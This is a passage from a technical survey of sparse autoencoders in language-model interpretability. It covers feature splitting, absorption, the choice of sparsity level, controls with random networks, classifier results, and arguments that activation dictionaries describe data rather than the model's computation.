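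Runs can agree more without finding better features. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, and so does rerunning an SAE with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities between them may not be independent evidence of shared features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable atoms but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

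### Feature splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features, partly because of feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a single atom for base64 text in one dictionary and narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

If the activations for base64 letters and digits point in directions 30 degrees apart, a single atom halfway between them misses sin²15°, or about 7%, of their energy. Two atoms, one in each direction, capture all of it, and each code still has only one non-zero coefficient. Splitting the atom therefore lowers the loss whether or not the model treats base64 text as a single category. The improvement is just as large on new text, so splitting is not sample overfitting.

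In feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a general atom fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one atom for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but if the "lion" atom points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone, which makes the code sparser and lowers the L1 penalty. The "starts with L" atom is then inactive on "lion" but still active on other words that start with L.

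Merging the directions does not reduce accuracy, because "lion" always starts with L. A dictionary too small to have a "lion" atom would not have this problem. Adding atoms can therefore lower the loss while giving the general atom exceptions that a researcher could easily overlook.

Absorption occurs because the training objective rewards sparser codes. More data should not change that, and Ghosh and colleagues found no systematic fall in absorption as they increased the training data. Their SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. Absorption is probably not the main cause of disagreement between seeds, since longer training increases absorption but also improves agreement.

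### Composed features

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but an SAE can also merge features that occur independently. Suppose each image shows a circle or a triangle, coloured red or green, and all four combinations occur. A small network represents the two shapes as opposite directions on one axis and the two colours as opposite directions on a perpendicular axis. The intended dictionary has four atoms, one for each shape and one for each colour. But four atoms along the diagonals, one for each combination such as "green circle", can reconstruct the activations just as well.

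The strengths of the features determine which dictionary has the lower L1 penalty. If shape and colour always have the same strength, the dictionary of diagonal atoms has the lower penalty, for the same reason as in absorption. SAEs trained on toy networks of this kind tend to learn these combinations of shape and colour. This is hardly a mistake, because all the activations lie on the diagonals and contain no evidence of the separate features.

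The result is more surprising when the strengths x and y vary independently between 0 and 1, so that the activations fill a square. The separate atoms have an L1 norm of x + y, which averages 1. The diagonal atoms have a norm of √2 times the larger of x and y, which averages 0.94. The diagonal atoms therefore still have the lower penalty, and toy SAEs learn them here too. If more than about 22% of the images showed only a shape or only a colour, the separate atoms would have the lower penalty.

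Combination atoms return in a larger dictionary because it has room for them alongside the separate shape and colour atoms. With a shape at strength 0.8 and a colour at strength 0.5, the separate atoms give an L1 norm of 1.3. Using a combination atom for 0.5 of each and a shape atom for the remaining 0.3 reduces the norm to about 1.01. The extra atoms lower the loss but don't represent any feature that the first four didn't already cover.

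### The wrong number of active atoms

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they can also mix features if the limit on active atoms is too low. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular unit vectors, the inputs A, B and A + B are equally common, and an SAE has two atoms but can use only one per input. If its atoms are A and B, it reconstructs the inputs A and B exactly and has a squared error of 1 on A + B.

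Tilting the first atom from A towards B by an angle θ raises the error on A alone to sin²θ and lowers the error on A + B to 1 − sin 2θ. For a small angle, the increase is about θ² and the decrease about 2θ, so a slight tilt reduces the total error. The best angle is about 32 degrees, which reduces the total error over the three inputs from 1 to 0.38.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in larger experiments. They generated 15 million artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 features active at a time, and trained BatchTopK SAEs on them. These SAEs limit the average number of active atoms per input (L0) across a batch. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every atom mixed several features, yet the SAE's error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's error of 4.88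 under the same limit.

Each atom also contained parts of other features, with a positive sign for features that often occurred together and a negative sign for those that rarely did. An atom for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

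The artificial data had plenty of samples and no noise or superposition. Sample overfitting and noise fitting therefore can't explain the mixing, which comes from minimising the error under the wrong L0 limit. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also led to mixed atoms, but many other atoms were still correct.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the atoms overlap by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few atoms also worked best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

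The evidence for language models is weaker than for the artificial data. Some of the overlap curves were nearly flat over a wide range, and a classifier can work well without true features. There may also be no single correct L0, since a limit of 750 seemed too high for some atoms and too low for others.

Song and colleagues suggest using agreement between seeds to choose an SAE's sparsity, because agreement should fall if the limit on active atoms is either too low or too high. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs on GPT-2, the share of stable atoms was 62% with 32 active and 50% with 80. If GPT-2's true L0 is well above 80, choosing the most reproducible SAE would mean choosing worse features.

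### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Judging dictionaries only by error and sparsity favours very large ones with very few active atoms. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) propose instead minimising description length, the amount of information needed to communicate the activations to a given accuracy. Anthropic's total-information measure of May 2023 was based on a similar idea.

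Ayonrinde and Pearce tested description length as a criterion on MNIST digits. A large enough dictionary could have an atom for each training image, which would make the codes extremely sparse but would memorise the data. Atoms for tiny fragments would be reusable, but each digit would need many of them. Atoms for substantial line segments gave the shortest descriptions. Description length can therefore penalise a form of sample overfitting that sparsity encourages.

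Minimizing description length does not necessarily separate composed features. Suppose each input has one of three shapes and one of five colours, and the shape and colour are always equally strong. For each input, a dictionary of all 15 combinations needs 3.9 bits to name the active atom, plus one coefficient. A dictionary of eight separate features needs 4.8 bits to name the two active atoms, plus two coefficients. The second dictionary's only advantage is that it has seven fewer atoms to describe, which is negligible when the data contains billions of activations.

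Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that description length can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size. Description lengths can only be compared fairly between SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error, and changing L0 changes that error.

### More data and more compute

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 examined how the training loss of SAEs depends on compute. Compute is proportional to the number of atoms times the number of training steps, so on a fixed budget, using more atoms means training for fewer steps. The team trained SAEs of many sizes on a four-layer language model and looked for the combination of atoms and steps with the lowest loss at each budget.

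In the same notes, Anthropic reported that better training methods had made much larger dictionaries practical. Its 2023 setup often produced dead or nearly identical atoms at large sizes. With the new methods, fewer than 1% of atoms were dead, and the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew to several million atoms.

New atoms should lower the loss whether they are real features, splits or combinations. When L0 is too low, the wrong dictionary can even have a lower loss than the true one. Better optimisation removes failures such as dead atoms, but it may also make absorption and mixing more likely, because those solutions have a lower loss. Two SAEs can also have almost the same loss but very different codes. Anthropic found cases where halving the number of atoms and doubling the training time changed the error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

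More data helps in some respects. The share of ReLU atoms that closely matched Ghosh and colleagues' reference SAE rose from 28% to 47% as the training data grew from 5 million to 50 million activations. They say they kept the number of steps fixed and used each activation only once, but both can't be true if the batch size was constant, so some of the rise may be due to longer training. The matches may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs they give as examples, the atom has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

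Paulo and Belrose found that runs with independent seeds agreed more on their features after longer training but less when the dictionaries were larger, so the effect of more compute depends on how researchers use it. Anthropic's team measured loss but did not report whether repeated runs found the same features, so its measurements can't show which effect would dominate. The team warned that loss is an imperfect guide to how useful the features are, and that the relationship between the two might not hold at large enough scale.

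## Whether features reflect the model and hold on new data, 2023–2026

Two SAE training runs can find the same atom simply because it describes the text. A network's activations depend on its input as well as on what it has learned, and an SAE is trained only on those activations. An atom for the word "file" could come from any network that gives each word its own vector, even an untrained one.

Finding similar atoms in separately trained networks also doesn't prove that the atoms reflect the models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model on the same text, from different random weights, and found close counterparts for many of their atoms. The correlation in activity between the two models was 0.91 for the Arabic script atoms and 0.92 for the DNA sequence atoms. The team took such matches as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. But both models were trained on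 the same text, so an SAE that only described the text would also produce matching atoms. The atoms' effects on the output are better evidence, and in both models the Arabic atom made Arabic characters more likely to come next.

### A transformer with shuffled weights

As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys the structure learned in training. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's atoms responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team couldn't make much sense of them.

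The shuffled model's atoms nevertheless had a higher median automated score than the trained model's. To produce the scores, Claude described each atom from examples and used the description to predict the atom's activity on new text. Atoms that respond to a single token are very easy to describe. The team counted an atom as single-token if its activation peaked on the same token in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled model had more of these atoms, and they responded to the same token even when weakly active. Among the remaining atoms, the trained model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about the same as polysemantic neurons.

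Human scoring favoured the trained model, partly because 3 of the scale's 14 points were for sensible effects on the output, which a shuffled model can't have. A perfectly consistent single-token atom in the shuffled model could therefore score at most 11, below the trained model's median of 12.

Claude did no better than guessing when it judged which tokens an atom should make more likely in the shuffled model. A shuffled model was bound to fail this test because its predictions are meaningless. The comparison confirms that training produces the sensible effects, but we can't use it to determine how many of the trained model's atoms merely describe text.

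Single-token atoms can be informative. For the trained model, a small dictionary had an atom for the token "P" at the start of a word, and larger dictionaries split it into atoms for "P" in different contexts, whose effects on the output differed. The original atom was a coarse version of distinctions the model uses.

This is closest to recovery beyond the model, because the structure in the activations is real but no learned computation uses it. It is not sample overfitting or noise fitting, since an atom for "file" in a shuffled model describes the activations accurately and would work just as well on new text.

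### Untrained transformers of different sizes

Anthropic's control had only one layer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at many layers, using 64 atoms per dimension and 32 active atoms per token. Besides the trained models, they used:

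- the same models with the weights they had before training;
- models with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- models randomised in the same way except for the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

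Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 atoms from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the descriptions to predict whether those tokens activated the atom. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. The randomised models did relatively worse at 70 million parameters, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In many settings, the randomised models' reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's.

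Heap and colleagues write that the automated scores in Anthropic's experiment distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one. That is true of the scores for output effects. But on the scores based on activity, the kind Heap and colleagues used, the shuffled model had a higher median than the trained one.

Too little training data could make all SAEs look alike. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions and its SAEs had about 262,000 atoms, so the 100 million training tokens came to about 380 per atom. Heap and colleagues got similar results with a billion tokens, but only on smaller models, so this check doesn't cover Pythia-6.9B, which had the most striking overlap.

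Another of their experiments shows that description scores are poor at detecting a bad dictionary. They trained SAEs for Pythia-1B on just one million tokens, fewer than eight per atom at the usual dictionary size. Reconstruction was much worse than with a billion tokens, yet the description scores fell only slightly in the earliest layers, though they fell sharply in later ones. An atom fitted to a few tokens can still be easy to describe if those tokens are all the same word.

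### Measuring how specific an atom is to one token

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished trained models from randomised ones. They calculated the entropy of each atom's activity across tokens, which is zero if all the activity falls on one token and rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased from early to later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower, and the atoms did not become more complex in later layers.

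In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one atom in layer 12 responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or sports shoes. In layer 16 of the trained model, an atom responded to numbers. Most of the examples that Heap and colleagues print are house numbers in European addresses. Different numbers activated the atom, so it depended on context and not just on the token.

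The noise control had the highest entropy in many layers, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate a meaningful atom. The trained model differed in that some of its atoms had both high entropy and a good description score, whereas in the randomised models, atoms that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions. Atoms with both are evidence that the model has learned to represent something, but interventions are needed to test whether it uses the representation.

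Language may be an unusually easy case for random networks, because words are already meaningful units in the input. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. A knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the arrangement of several pieces, so a network has to compute it.

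### Why random networks produce readable atoms

One explanation that Heap and colleagues suggest is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves this. If an input is x = Dz + noise, with a sparse code z, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise).

The result has the same sparse code as before, with the atoms WD in place of D. This is not exact for the nonlinear steps in transformers, but a small example suggested that those steps preserve much of the structure.

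Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks can make data look sparser than it is. They used the Conjecture team's method to generate artificial data, then generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. As expected, SAEs reconstructed the artificial data with much sparser codes than the noise. The difference nearly disappeared after both passed through a random two-layer network, and they concluded that the outputs of such networks are fairly sparse regardless of the input. A good trade-off between error and sparsity can therefore come from the network's architecture even when the input has no features.

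Sparsity produced by the network probably isn't enough to make atoms readable, though. In the noise control, the activations also passed through a network, but the descriptions were almost useless. In the randomised models, by contrast, each word had the same vector every time it occurred, which gave an atom something nameable to respond to. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in full transformers.

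They also say they aren't claiming that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned. Gerasimov and colleagues did distinguish a trained GPT-2 from a random one using repeated runs, since they found few stable atoms in the random model.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Researchers can also keep the language model unchanged and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained everything else. The second trained the dictionary too, but kept each atom at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder directions were random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the dictionary were trained.

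The table shows the average of three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 atoms, about 160 of them active per token, and was trained on 500 million tokens. The classifiers use the one or five atoms that best indicate a concept, such as a programming language. The editing score comes from RAVEL.

| SAE | Variance explained | One-atom classifier | Five-atom classifier | Editing score |
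|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs "match" fully trained ones, but their own statistics weaken that conclusion. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on one-atom classifiers and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each kind, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the methods are equal.

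The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of 0.5. They average RAVEL's two parts, and an edit that does nothing gets 0 for changing the target attribute and 1 for preserving the others. The fixed random dictionary scored barely above this baseline. In layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so we can learn little about the features from their similar scores there.

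Atoms kept near a random start did edit as well as trained ones, and this is the most surprising of the results. However, a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. If r is an atom's starting direction and f is a true feature perpendicular to it, the atom can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f,

which still has length 1 and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The best match for f among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically be only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an atom has almost no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature exactly under this restriction, which is true, but it can still point partly towards one. Several such atoms used together could also cancel out much of their random parts. A tighter limit of 0.95 still permits a similarity of 0.31 with the feature, and the editing score then fell only to 0.68.

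Both kinds of SAE have a trained encoder, which decides when an atom is active. The classifiers and description scores depend only on that decision, so they measure a part that is still trained when the dictionary is fixed at random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder may learn to select useful combinations from a random dictionary, though they haven't confirmed this.

The random encoder is a better control for those tests, and it did clearly worse. About 30% of its atoms had a description score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and guessing gives 0.5. Some of the random encoder's atoms were readable because similar passages have similar activations, so a random direction with a high threshold can pick out a group of related passages. Each meaningless atom on the plane in the first section responded to one wedge in much the same way.

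Still, the experiment shows that an SAE can score respectably on any one of these tests without well-learned atoms. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs, and they recommend reporting how far new designs exceed these baselines.

### Reconstruction without the rare features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. That is 32 features per dimension, a much harder test than the Conjecture team's two. Elhage and colleagues' rough formula for capacity gives a limit of about 3,150 such features in 100 dimensions, so the data was near the limit.

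When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a match with a similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to find the dictionary. The other designs reached a wrong solution that reconstructed the data fairly well, and they can't have been fitting noise because the data had none.

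In a more realistic version, some features were active on 6% of inputs and others on only three in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Reconstruction hides this failure because rare features contribute so little to the error. A short calculation from the distribution they used shows that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE that missed the rarer half would reconstruct the data almost as well. Held-out data would not reveal the problem, since rare features are just as rare there. An unusual but dangerous feature that a safety researcher hopes to find may be in the missing half.

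### Classifiers on new kinds of data

Features might also be useful for classifying data unlike the training examples. A classifier for harmful requests that relies on a true "harmful intent" feature should keep working when the wording changes, whereas one that relies on accidental patterns should fail. A classifier that uses only a few dictionary atoms also has less room to overfit than one that weights every entry of an activation.

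In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then evaluated them on prompts from other sources. The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a learned weighted sum of the raw activation's entries, and it worked almost perfectly even on the other sources. Classifiers that used a limited number of SAE atoms fit the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on prompts from other sources.

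The usual held-out test would have missed this problem because it uses data from the same source as the training data. The classifier may have caused some of it by choosing the wrong atoms. But linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the raw activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Further training of the SAE on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. A dictionary can therefore depend on the kind of text it learned from even if it has seen far too much of that text to overfit the sample. After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

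Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered more situations in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared SAE classifiers with simple alternatives, such as logistic regression on raw activations, when examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets. With enough datasets, any reasonable method will win on a few by luck, so they also added SAEs to a set of methods and used validation data to choose among them. Adding SAEs didn't consistently improve the results.

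This does not necessarily contradict Coates and Ng, who found that sparse coding helped most when labels were scarce. They compared two ways of encoding images with the same dictionary, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse codes with activations that a language model had already organised. A linear probe on such activations is a strong baseline because its direction is fitted to labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE's directions are learned without those labels. An atom could therefore represent a true feature and still classify the concept less accurately than the probe.

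### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect or change it. A linear probe needs labels, so it can't suggest a concept nobody has thought of, whereas an SAE produces thousands of candidates that people can read through. To support this, Peng and colleagues sort earlier findings by whether the task was to act on known concepts or discover unknown ones, and they classify the successes, such as generating hypotheses from large collections of text, as discovery.

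The distinction explains why an SAE can perform worse than a probe and still be useful. Overfitting is still a risk, but it now comes from selecting atoms. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 atoms for differences between two sets of texts and accepts any difference that would occur by chance at most 1% of the time. If there are no real differences, about 100 atoms will pass. Testing those atoms on new texts would eliminate most of them.

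An atom that passes such a test is a useful finding for someone studying the texts, even if the language model does not use it. Someone studying the model needs stronger evidence, because an atom from an untrained network could pass the same test.

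## The argument that activation dictionaries treat a symptom, 2024–2026

Understanding a model requires knowing which parts of an activation the model uses, and training an SAE doesn't provide that information. Since 2024, several researchers have argued that this limits any dictionary trained on activations, no matter how good its encoder is or how much data it has. They see tangled activations as a symptom of how the network computes, and argue that a dictionary makes the activations easier to read without explaining the computation.

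### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish two meanings of "feature". Features of the activations describe statistical patterns in the activations at one layer. Features of the model are the variables that the model's own computations use. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that SAEs and similar methods are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model.

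Activations are transformed inputs, so they carry over patterns in the data that the model never learned to use. Suppose a model computes a function of two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent. If all the data lie on a complicated curve, the activations will lie on a curve too. An SAE can lower its loss by assigning atoms to segments of that curve, which describes the data better but brings the atoms no closer to what the model computes.

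This is recovery beyond the model, which Bricken and colleagues hoped to avoid by using a weak encoder. A weak encoder wouldn't prevent it here, because Michaud and colleagues' SAEs divided a circle into arcs with an ordinary one-pass encoder, and an SAE could do the same with a curve that the model ignores.

Even when the model does use the curve, the SAE may divide it differently from the model. The model might approximate the curve with 100 directions, placed closely together only where later layers need precision. An SAE with 500 atoms would place them according to the data and the reconstruction error. Both descriptions would be sparse, but most of the directions would differ.

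The same problem affects composed features, such as a single atom for "green circle". SAEs often learn these because they make the code sparser. The authors point out in replies to the post's readers that sparsity can also favour separate features. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, a code needs either nine combined features or six separate ones. A well-tuned SAE would then learn the separate features, even if the model's later layers used the combinations.

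### Directions that later layers ignore

In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, a layer's ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the weighted sum that gives x². Nothing in the activations marks this direction as special, so an SAE would probably miss it.

In a version with two neurons, the neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them to get the absolute value of x. An input of 3 produces the activation (3, 0), and an input of −3 produces (0, 3). An SAE with two atoms would learn one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active atom, and both atoms would be easy to name. But the sign of x doesn't affect the next layer's output, because that layer uses only the sum. The example has no superposition, since the layer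 has two neurons and two directions.

The derivative of the output with respect to the two neurons is (1, 1) for every input, which is the direction the next layer uses. A reader of the post made the same observation about the x² example. Information about later computation can therefore reveal a direction that the activations alone do not.

The problem would be harder to notice in a real network. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. An SAE might find several directions for each function. All of them would be active on relevant inputs and appear meaningful, but later layers would use only one of them.

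### The animal example

The difference also appears in an imaginary network that draws animals on request. The first half of the network turns the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the second half draws a picture from them. An SAE trained on activations in the second half might find atoms for "giraffe" and "elephant", because one active atom per picture is sparser than fifty. The atoms would be readable and would respond reliably to the right requests, but the second half never treats a giraffe as a unit. Given suitable values of the fifty numbers, it could draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none.

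Language models may be less vulnerable because they cover many unrelated subjects, and any one passage involves only a few. A dictionary of limited size may not have room for 1,000 animals, when 50 attributes would cover them all. But the pressure to learn attributes instead of individual animals weakens as the dictionary grows, and large SAEs do split broad features into narrow ones.

In a fuller version of the example, Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, describes a language model that uses both animals and attributes. It represents 1,000 animals in a fifty-dimensional space, and each animal's direction is a combination of attributes. Some circuits (parts of the network that do a particular job) look up facts about elephants. Others read furriness to predict allergies, or read a size direction that also applies to houses and economies. The activation x can be written in two ways,

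x = Σ cᵢfᵢ = Σ aⱼgⱼ,

where the fᵢ are animal directions and the gⱼ are attribute directions.

If the dictionary contains only animals, the circuit that reads size appears to depend on up to 1,000 atoms. If it contains only attributes, the circuit for facts about elephants appears to depend on fifty. If it contains both, the animal and attribute sums add up to 2x, so the coefficients have to be reduced, for example by halving them. The elephant circuit then appears to get half its input from the elephant atom and half from the attributes. No single dictionary has coefficients that match what all the circuits read.

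One reader objected that the attributes are the real units in this example, since the model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that some combinations still matter in their own right because circuits use them as inputs, and a description in terms of attributes would hide those circuits. The elephant direction's overlap with any one attribute is also only about 1/√50, or 0.14, so the model could add "tiny" to "elephant" with little interference.

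Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common in language models, because there is little reason for different circuits to share one set of directions. This thought experiment shows that a model can have linear features without a single correct dictionary, but not how often this happens.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, one of the Google DeepMind researchers who later reported the negative results for SAE classifiers, published *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* in 2024. He accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts the stronger claim that directions with simple, nameable meanings account for nearly everything a network computes.

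A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a clear job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could contain directions like this, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate them would struggle to interpret them. A network could also follow a rule that no direction represents. For example, many small circuits might together produce legal knight moves in chess.

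Smith also gives some evidence from small Pythia models, where he found SAE atoms that helped a circuit track whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the texts that activated them most, many of these atoms seemed to have a narrower meaning. Researchers often use such texts to name atoms, but they can give the wrong impression of what an atom does in a particular circuit.

These doubts apply most directly to Elhage and colleagues' goal of listing every feature, since some of the computation may have no corresponding features. Smith, who worked on SAEs, thought they could be useful without the strong hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also count it as a limitation that sparse dictionaries describe activations rather than the mechanisms behind them.

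### What reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is also incomplete, and the usual scores understate how much is missing. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 2, but is 3 with an SAE inserted and 13 with the layer's activations set to zero. The SAE has "recovered" 10/11, or 91%, of the loss, even though a language model with a loss of 3 is much worse than one with a loss of 2. Bushnaq prefers to measure how much training compute it would take to match the loss of the model with the SAE inserted. He guesses that, by this measure, most SAEs preserve 1–10% of the original compute or less. The best figure he knew of was 10%, for an SAE with 16 million atoms on one layer of GPT-4.

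The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct could contain computations that no atom represents. The loss also doesn't always determine a unique code, because an SAE with two identical atoms can split a coefficient between them without changing the reconstruction or the L1 penalty.

### Why activations are hard to read

According to the superposition hypothesis, unreadable activations are a symptom of limited capacity. If so, a dictionary is a reasonable response because the features exist and only need separating. The evidence for this explanation is less direct in language models than in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. SAEs find more readable atoms than a layer has dimensions, but they also find readable atoms in networks with random weights.

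Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed that neurons can become polysemantic by accident, even when there are plenty of them. Random initial weights may make one neuron the best match for two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both connections. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. The evidence comes from mathematics and experiments on small networks, so it is unclear how much this effect contributes to polysemanticity in language models. A dictionary could still find these features, but a different training method might have prevented them from sharing a neuron.

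Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose a more serious problem, which they call fractured entangled representation: a network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, which are entangled with unrelated concepts. They compared networks that each generate a single picture, such as a skull. Some evolved through an open-ended process in which people chose the images they liked, while others learned to reproduce the same pictures by gradient descent. The outputs were almost identical, but the evolved networks had orderly parts, such as a weight that opened and closed the skull's mouth. Changing weights in the networks trained by gradient descent tended to distort the picture in less meaningful ways.

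If language models are fractured in this way, a dictionary can't recover a single "mouth" feature, because the network never learned one. It could only find the pieces, or a pattern in the data that ties them together. However, Kumar and colleagues' results don't show that language models are fractured. Their direct evidence comes from very small networks trained on one image each, and the evolved networks had an entirely different history from the trained ones.

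More than one of these causes could apply to the same model. Some researchers have tried to train models so that their activations are readable from the start. Others have kept the trained model and changed what the interpretability method learns from.

### Dictionaries that learn from the model's computation

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and dictionary as an ordinary SAE, but a different objective. Training inserts the reconstruction into the model, runs the remaining layers, and minimises

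KL(original output ‖ output with the reconstruction) + λ‖s‖₁.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here measures how much the model's predictions change. The SAE does not reduce this divergence by reconstructing a pattern that has no effect on the output.

In the absolute-value example, this objective leads to the right answer. An atom along (1, 1) can reconstruct the activation (3, 0) as (1.5, 1.5), which has the same sum and therefore the same output. This would be a large error under an ordinary SAE's objective, but it adds no error under the end-to-end one. It also lowers the L1 penalty from 3λ to about 2.12λ, so one atom replaces the separate atoms for positive and negative numbers.

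In the 2024 paper that introduced them, end-to-end SAEs preserved more of GPT-2 Small's performance than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active atoms, and were about as easy to interpret. However, an end-to-end SAE could produce the right output through computations the model doesn't normally use. To discourage this, a second version was tested that has to match the activations of later layers. Neither version removes the preference for sparse codes, so either could still learn a single "green circle" atom when the model uses colour and shape separately.

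A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding one activation. Each atom then has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another across the layer. In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. For the absolute-value layer, a transcoder may still need separate units for positive and negative inputs, but both would write the same output, so a researcher could see that later layers can't distinguish the two.

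Transcoders don't solve every problem raised in Chughtai and Bushnaq's post. One reader described a layer that only rotates a plane. The data lie on a curve, but the model doesn't use the curve. A transcoder would divide the curve into segments and predict the rotated segments from the original ones. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that ordinary transcoders have problems similar to those of SAEs.

### Taking the weights apart

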